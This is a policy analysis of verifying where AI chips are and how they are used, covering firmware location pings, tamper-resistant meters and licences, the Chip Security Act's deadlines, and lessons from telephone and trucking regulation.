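Knowing a data centre's address does not guarantee access to the chips inside. Huang told senators that when Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centres, it got the impression that Megaspeed did not want anyone to look at "some of the boxes". Megaspeed needed Nvidia's goodwill because Nvidia was its supplier. A government fitting tamper-protected units abroad would also need the host country's permission.

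Scher and Thiergart propose that owners first declare their chips and inspectors visit to check the declarations. Cameras or on-chip features would then make sure that the declared chips are not moved. For future chips, monitoring could begin at the fabrication plant, where every chip has a known origin. The plan assumes that governments badly want an agreement to work. It would cover most of the world's computing power fairly easily, because most of it appears to be in the United States, much of it in very large data centres. It would be much worse at finding the several hundred thousand chips that smugglers have already taken to China, which nobody there has reason to declare.

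A retrofit is therefore better suited to an agreement about what known data centres do than to export enforcement, because the units would mostly end up on chips that had not been smuggled.

### Metering and licensing inside the chip

An on-chip meter counts the operations a chip performs and reports the total. A licence check stops the chip when its permission runs out. O'Gara and colleagues call this offline licensing because the chip can check the licence without contacting a server.

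Ansari compares three ways to build these functions, and they differ greatly in what they ask of the chip.

The cheapest option is to adapt existing counters, such as those on the H100 that track its operations, the data moving through its connections, its memory accesses and its power use. A government could set a maximum for each counter in a licence, though this would need some extra logic. Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and users can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers this approach the weakest against an owner who cheats. It could still give a regulator useful figures from companies willing to report honestly, and some version of it might run on chips already sold.

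The FlexHEG unit is another route, because a guarantee processor that sees all the traffic can keep the count.

The third, which Petrie designed, builds the licence check into the silicon. Thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, and each controls some logic that the chip can't work without. Each block stores an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. To top it up, the owner obtains a licence from the issuing authority, and the block checks the licence's digital signature with a public key in read-only memory. Each licence is valid only for a new random number generated by the block, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. When the allowance reaches zero, the logic that the block controls stops working.

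Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to disable a great many blocks, but they are spread across the chip with no enclosure to protect them.

An H100 running at a third of its peak speed performs roughly 3 × 10^19 operations a day, so a licence for 10^21 operations would last about 35 days. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the revoked US executive order, would use 100,000 such licences. The issuer would notice if one company asked for that many, but it would still need other evidence to tell whether 100,000 chips were doing one training run or answering customers' questions.

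Licensing is also the most contentious feature, because it resembles the kill switches that Nvidia rejected in 2025. Burga, who supports location checks, worries about the security of geofencing, which disables a chip outside an approved area. Whoever can shut chips down might do so unilaterally, and someone else might gain the same power. An offline licence avoids part of this problem because the issuer sends no shutdown command for an intruder to imitate. But the issuer can still refuse to renew the licence, and the owner of a $300 million data centre would then have a few weeks to persuade the issuer to reconsider.

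The Chip Security Act does not require anything that hinders a chip's functions, so requiring a licence to operate chips would need a separate law. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would do this for advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. The requirement could be applied to existing chips only through firmware or a network check, which a hostile owner could attack more easily than a circuit built into the chip.

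### How long new silicon takes

Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and that the feature would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If firms began in January 2027, the first chips with metering would appear between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and coverage would become wide enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

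One recent security feature supports the shorter end of the range of development times. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which began shipping in volume about two years after the H100, added protection for the links between GPUs. Customers wanted the feature, and Nvidia already knew how to encrypt data. Building a meter that resists tampering by its owner is a newer problem. Software can also add delay, as it did with the H100's confidential computing.

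Four years seems slow for a feature to spread, given how fast the chip stock is growing. At the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, a feature in every new chip would reach about 98% of computing power in four years, and even at 1.5-fold it would reach 80%. Aarne and colleagues may have expected slower growth or defined "widespread" strictly. A strict definition makes sense for metering, because a developer who wanted to hide a large training run would look for the remaining unmetered chips.

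Development time matters more than the spread in growth rates. Even with 1.5-fold annual growth, the stock of unmetered computing power would almost double in 18 months of development and grow fivefold in four years.

Ansari sees another reason to start early. A handful of companies now design and make nearly all advanced AI chips, so a government needs to persuade only a few firms. The longer the work takes, the more chips may come from makers that ignore the rule.

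### Measuring old chips from outside

Regulators can learn some of what existing chips are doing without changing the chips. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now, but they don't cover companies that own their chips, and a customer can split its work among several providers.

Electricity meters also cover owners. At 700 watts each, the 40,000 H100s needed for a run of 10^26 operations would draw 28 megawatts before cooling. That is hard to hide, but climate models and other scientific computing also draw steady power. Researchers have trained classifiers to identify AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity, and some reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Those results came from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an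 operator who disguises training as something else.

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical instead of trying to detect them. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data that can leave a group of, for example, 128 chips, while letting chips inside the group exchange data at full speed. The outside connection could carry a chatbot's replies to its users, but not the far larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code, though inspectors would have to visit the data centre and keep monitoring it. For a treaty partner that already admits inspectors, this may be the most useful limit to put on chips made without a meter.

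The table gives the earliest stage at which each feature can be added and the time to deploy it from the start of work.

| Mechanism | Earliest stage | Can it reach chips already sold? | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that reports location | Installation in a data centre | Yes, if the owner installs it | Available since December 2025 |
| Firmware that signs replies to pings | Firmware loading at the factory | Yes, if the chip has a certified key | Probably months to write; installation depends on owners |
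| Counts from existing performance counters | Firmware loading at the factory | Yes, for owners who cooperate | No published estimate |
| Tamper-protected unit beside the chip (FlexHEG) | Board assembly | Yes, if technicians can find and open the server | One to two years to develop, about one more to produce and fit |
| Tamper-resistant meter or licence check in the silicon | Chip design | No | 18 months to 4 years to develop, about 4 more to spread |

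## When should AI chip makers be required to build verification in?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in regulating new technology. At first a government can change the technology cheaply but doesn't yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early royal commission on the motor car, whose members thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

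The telephone rules show the risks of acting early and of acting late. The FCC wrote its 1996 rule on 911 calls around network equipment, and three years later it had to rewrite the rule because phones were becoming able to determine their own location. Congress passed CALEA when carriers already had thousands of switches in service, and the FBI spent about $450 million on software for them.

Collingridge thought better forecasting could not get governments out of the dilemma, and advised them to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse and to look for mistakes early. For AI chips, this advice favours acting sooner on firmware than on silicon, because a maker can still correct firmware after sale.

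### The Chip Security Act's timetable

In May 2025, Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the House version of the *Chip Security Act*, which would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 allowed more time. In June, Huizenga proposed adding a similar text to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

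| Step | May 2025 text | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | No such step | 210 days after the law passes |
| Commerce publishes a draft rule | No such step | 270 days |
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | 180 days | One year |
| Exporters must report diversion or tampering | 180 days | Commerce may include this in the one-year rule |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years, then yearly for three more |
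| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | Up to two years after the assessment | Up to two years after the assessment, if it chooses |

Stronger mechanisms could therefore arrive as late as three years after enactment under the 2025 text and four years under the 2026 text. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its recommendations by late July 2027 and a draft rule by late September. It would then have about three months to collect comments and finish the rule.

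The 2026 text loosened the duties as well as delaying them. The 2025 text required Commerce to impose any stronger mechanism it judged appropriate, but under the 2026 text it "may" do so. The 2025 text also required Commerce to study ways of verifying what a chip is computing and of changing how stolen chips work, and the 2026 text includes neither topic. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's March version, in which the final rule "includes" a duty to report chips that fail verification. The June version changed this to "may include".

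The June text of the bill would give Commerce much more latitude than a requirement to put trackers directly on chips, which is how BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, an analysis by a London think tank, describes the bill. Commerce could accept on-site audits, or a statement from a US-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for, and it could require different mechanisms in different regions. The text also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, though Commerce might still try to require new hardware on its own initiative.

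The duty applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already installed in a Malaysian data centre when the rule starts would be exempt until someone re-exports or transfers it. Commerce could still check the location of chips exported before the rule started and record who has them, but it would not have to.

The act has a good chance of becoming law soon. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That month, lawmakers were moving to attach three chip measures, and China objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By November, all three were candidates for the final bill (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*).

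On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last one needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that negotiators expected to release the package within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but the measures were not yet law on 4 December, and negotiators could still drop any of them. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied to strip a related chip measure from that year's defence bill.

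### The case for acting now

The best argument for requiring location checks on existing chips is that smugglers are moving those chips today. Mollman reported that Jensen Huang told senators "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Many existing chips could respond to a ping after a firmware update, and *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey 2026, Heritage Foundation) called such delay-based checks one of the most promising solutions.

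Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is further evidence that a basic check is ready. The software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). It estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Supporters also have a fair answer to privacy concerns. The CAIS Action Fund points out that chip operators already track each GPU's power consumption and temperature, which reveals more about a customer's business than the chip's region does.

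The truck and telephone retrofits had opposite results, and enforcement seems to explain most of the difference. Trucking companies faced a firm deadline and roadside inspections, while CALEA let carriers leave older switches unmodified until the government paid for the changes.

A retrofit of AI chips would be more like the truck retrofit if someone could penalise owners who ignored it. BIS can't send inspectors into foreign data centres at will, but Nvidia can refuse to sell new chips to a customer whose old ones don't report. That would be a serious threat to a cloud company that buys chips every year, but no threat to a shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment.

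Rehman wants Commerce to move faster than the bill requires, fearing that AI could cause a catastrophe before basic checks start in December 2027. Rehman has no legal experience and says the analysis isn't deeply researched, but rightly notes that the bill's dates are deadlines, so Commerce can act sooner. Rehman also wants Commerce to treat keeping a record of exported chips as a duty, because the record could help verify a later treaty.

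Starting the duty after a year instead of 180 days would let up to roughly 6 million to 14 million more H100-equivalents go abroad before it applied. In those extra six months, the second half of 2027, makers will sell about 21 million H100-equivalents if spending on chips stays at its 2026 level, or about 51 million if the stock of computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. At most 28% of them would leave the United States if exports follow the pattern since 2022.

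The argument against a shorter deadline is that regulators have rarely held to one. Among the telephone and vehicle rules, the shortest notice that a regulator held to seems to have been the 18 months for broadband wiretaps. Deadlines for new technology, such as CALEA's original four years, slipped when the standard came late. If a rule required signed pings within 180 days, Commerce would probably either postpone it or accept whatever companies already had.

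Commerce could take several steps early, though, because they need no new technology. An exporter that learns a chip is in the wrong country can report it by email, and Commerce can start a register of exported chips with a spreadsheet. Rehman also proposes replacing the bill's "periodic" inspections with random or very short-notice ones, since a company that knows the date can move things before the auditors arrive. BIS may not need the act for some of these steps. Avellar and Grunewald designed their checks on a chip's location, user and use to fit within BIS's existing regulatory framework, and BIS can already attach conditions to export licences.

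### The case for testing or studying first

CSET recommends a middle course in which each company responsible for chips would start with whichever form of location check it preferred, so that industry could develop and test several. After the testing period, BIS could require the best method or leave the choice open. CSET also wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmark servers, so that they are not run by anyone with a commercial interest in the results.

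The history of 911 location supports this approach, since handset-based location gained a large share of the market once the FCC let carriers choose between methods. But the FCC also set numerical accuracy standards for each method, which carriers had to meet whichever one they chose.

The June text of the Chip Security Act has no such numbers. It requires "reliable verification" and, for methods it doesn't name, "significant confidence". Companies that can choose their method will tend to pick the cheapest, which for many would be a signed statement. If nearly all of them chose that, the testing period would produce hardly any evidence about pings.

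Before testing starts, Commerce could set the error rates that a method must achieve. False alarms are fairly easy to measure. If n independent chips in known, permitted places all pass a check, a standard statistical rule puts the true false-alarm rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. So if 3,000 independent chips all passed, the rate would be below about 0.1%. But chips in the same building share a network connection and tend to fail together, so the number of sites matters more than the number of chips, and a trial of 3,000 chips at 30 sites may provide little more evidence than 30 independent chips.

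It is harder to measure how many cheats a check would catch, because smugglers won't volunteer to be tested. Commerce would have to pay skilled teams to take chips to prohibited locations and try to pass the check. Without these tests, a trial period would mostly measure how the check treats honest companies. The American logging rule, which let suppliers certify their own devices, shows the risk of skipping such tests.

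The chip industry would rather study verification before accepting any duty to build it in. Its trade group called tracking mandates untested and possibly infeasible, and Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged lawmakers to keep chip measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the industry. The best argument for studying first comes from CALEA. Congress set a deadline before industry and the FBI had settled the details, and carriers, courts and the FCC spent much of the next decade dealing with the consequences. A faulty check could also do more harm on AI chips than on telephone switches, because one piece of firmware might run on millions of chips. Some foreign customers might turn to Chinese suppliers if they distrusted the check.

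The June text already gives the industry some of what it wants. Commerce has to analyse costs and consult companies before it writes a rule, and assess every year how foreign chips compare with American ones. It can waive the requirements if it finds that they put an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers are inadequate.

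A study would be much less useful if no requirement followed it. Carmakers had their own reasons to install crash recorders without a mandate, but chip buyers get little from location checks, so chip makers have less reason to finish the work without a deadline. A study also can't settle some of the most important unknowns, such as how smugglers will respond, because little can be learned about that until they face a working check.

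If spending stays flat, delaying the requirement from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029 would also let about 124 million more H100-equivalents be sold without a check. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had taken about 3% of the world's AI computing power to China by the end of 2025. If they kept taking 3% of new sales, they would move about 3.7 million H100-equivalents during the delay, more than five times the estimated total through 2025, though a check would have caught only some of the chips smuggled in those two years.

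### Shipping the hardware dormant

Makers could also put verification hardware in new chips now, switched off, and let lawmakers decide later whether to use it. This addresses Collingridge's dilemma, because makers add the hardware while it is cheap, which nobody can do once a chip is finished, and the government decides how to use it once it knows more.

E911 is a partial precedent. The FCC required carriers that chose handset-based location to start selling locatable phones before most call centres could use the data. If the carriers had waited for the call centres, these phones would have started to spread only once the centres were ready.

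Building a dormant verification circuit into every chip can be worth the cost even if a law requiring verification is unlikely. Suppose the circuit adds $50 to the cost of each chip, and the only way to add verification to a chip without it is to attach a separate $1,000 unit. Including the circuit saves money on average if the chance of such a law is above 5%, because 5% of $1,000 is $50. Nobody has published either price, and a real calculation would also have to include the security risk of unused hardware.

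That risk is the main argument against a requirement. In Athens, intruders used a wiretap function that Vodafone had never bought and had no program to monitor. Buyers would have to trust future lawmakers as well as present ones. China's regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 when tracking was only a proposal in Congress, and a chip that contained a switched-off monitor would give foreign customers more reason to worry. A designer could reduce the worry by requiring signatures from more than one government to turn the function on.

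Makers could also build the wrong thing. Europe's cross-border truck operators had to replace the first version of the smart tachograph within about six years. The owner of an AI chip can't replace a circuit inside it, so a dormant meter that counted the wrong operations would be useless for as long as the chip lasted.

The safest dormant hardware would be simple enough to support several possible later rules. It would include secure storage for a key, a small signing circuit, and a counter that the owner can't reset. Firmware could later set what the counter records and who receives the results. The counter is the hardest part, since no published design has been shown to withstand tampering by a determined owner. The key storage and signing circuit are much less speculative, because Nvidia's recent GPUs already have them.

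### Why the earlier rules are an imperfect guide

The US telephone and trucking rules applied mainly to companies the regulator could reach. The FCC could fine a carrier, and state officers could stop a truck. Many AI chips are in countries where BIS has no authority, and some owners are actively hostile. C4ADS mapped routes by which restricted chips still reach China, including transshipment in Southeast Asia. It also mapped the ownership of a large chip importer already under US scrutiny. But a few companies design nearly all AI chips, which is a large advantage over E911, where the FCC had to wait for thousands of call centres.

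This combination is a reason to put early duties on makers. A few companies can agree on a message format much faster than thousands of owners can, and each of them sells into a market that BIS already licenses. It is also a reason not to make the government buy the feature, as the FBI did with wiretap software, because a sole supplier can charge what it likes. But the duty can't reach Huawei, which has a strong incentive to advertise chips without the feature.

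The stock of AI chips is growing so fast that even a late rule would soon cover most computing power, whereas a late rule for cars would take decades to reach most of the fleet. But each year of delay also leaves more chips without built-in verification for smugglers to seek out.

Probably the most awkward difference is that chip owners have little reason to want verification. People calling 911 want to be found, and vehicle recorders saved trucking companies money on paperwork. A company that rents out GPUs in Jakarta gains almost nothing by proving to the US government that they are there, unless it gets something in return. Both versions of the Chip Security Act take a first step toward such an offer by requiring Commerce to recommend whether export controls could be more flexible for chips that carry the mechanisms. If a working check meant a faster licence or a larger shipment, honest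 buyers would have a reason to want it, and refusing it would look more suspicious.

Commerce could make this voluntary offer well before it was ready to impose a requirement. The offer would attract the customers who are easiest to check and produce the data that CSET wants from a testing period. At first, it would do little about smugglers beyond reducing the number of unverified customers among whom they can hide.

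The June text also covers only chips that go abroad and does not direct Commerce to impose requirements on chips in the United States. A smuggler could buy an American server with no check installed and export it without a licence. That is already a crime, but the chip would not help anyone detect it. The gap would matter less if the check were in firmware, since Nvidia would probably rather maintain one version for all its chips. If the check were a special circuit fitted only to export models, the gap would remain.

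### A software duty in year one and a silicon duty in year four

Suppose a law passed at the end of 2026 requires every AI chip sold anywhere to be able to answer signed pings in firmware from the end of 2027. From the end of 2030, it also requires every new chip to have a tamper-resistant circuit, such as a meter. The end of 2030 is the latest date at which the June text would let Commerce impose stronger mechanisms after its first assessment. If Commerce announced the circuit requirement at the end of 2028, designers would have two years, near the short end of the 18 months to four years they may need.

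Growth of 2.6-fold a year through all four years would require implausibly high spending, so the figures below assume that spending stays at its 2026 level and that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. They don't subtract retired chips.

| When makers sell the chips | Computing power sold (H100-equivalents) | Firmware pings | Tamper-resistant circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2027 | 94 million | Only if owners install an update and the chip has a certified key | Never |
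| 2028 to 2030 | 216 million | From sale | Never |
| 2031 to 2033 | 474 million | From sale | From sale |

If a government skipped the software duty and waited for the circuit, computing power equal to 310 million H100s would have no verification feature at the end of 2030. The software duty would cut that to 94 million. If owners also updated chips holding 80% of this older computing power, about 19 million would remain. A law that applied only to exported chips would cover at most about 28% of each row in the table.

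The circuit would spread slowly at first. Chips with the circuit would account for 28% of all computing power sold to date one year after the silicon duty began, and 60% after three years. If chips last five years, everything sold before 2029 would be out of use by the end of 2033, but a quarter of the computing power still running then would rely on firmware alone. Verification would therefore have to rely mainly on firmware until about 2033, even for the owners best able to defeat it.

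Starting the software duty six months earlier would cover about 21 million more H100-equivalents, while starting the silicon duty one year earlier would put the circuit in the 91 million sold during 2030. The larger gain is in starting the design work sooner, though public argument has concentrated on the software deadline. Makers could start that work without waiting for Commerce's assessment in 2028. If they had a general-purpose signing circuit and counter ready for chips sold from the start of 2029, and left them switched off, 162 million H100-equivalents would already have them when a silicon duty began in year four.

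Retrofitted firmware and built-in circuits would also suit different chip owners. Mandatory firmware checks can show that a cooperative cloud company's chips are where its licence says they are, and they can expose a careless reseller. Built-in circuits are meant for owners with the money and skill to attack the firmware. Most known smuggling has relied on shell companies and false paperwork, which suggests that the weaker firmware checks would be useful for some years. Smugglers will adapt to them, so the circuits need to be in development before that happens.
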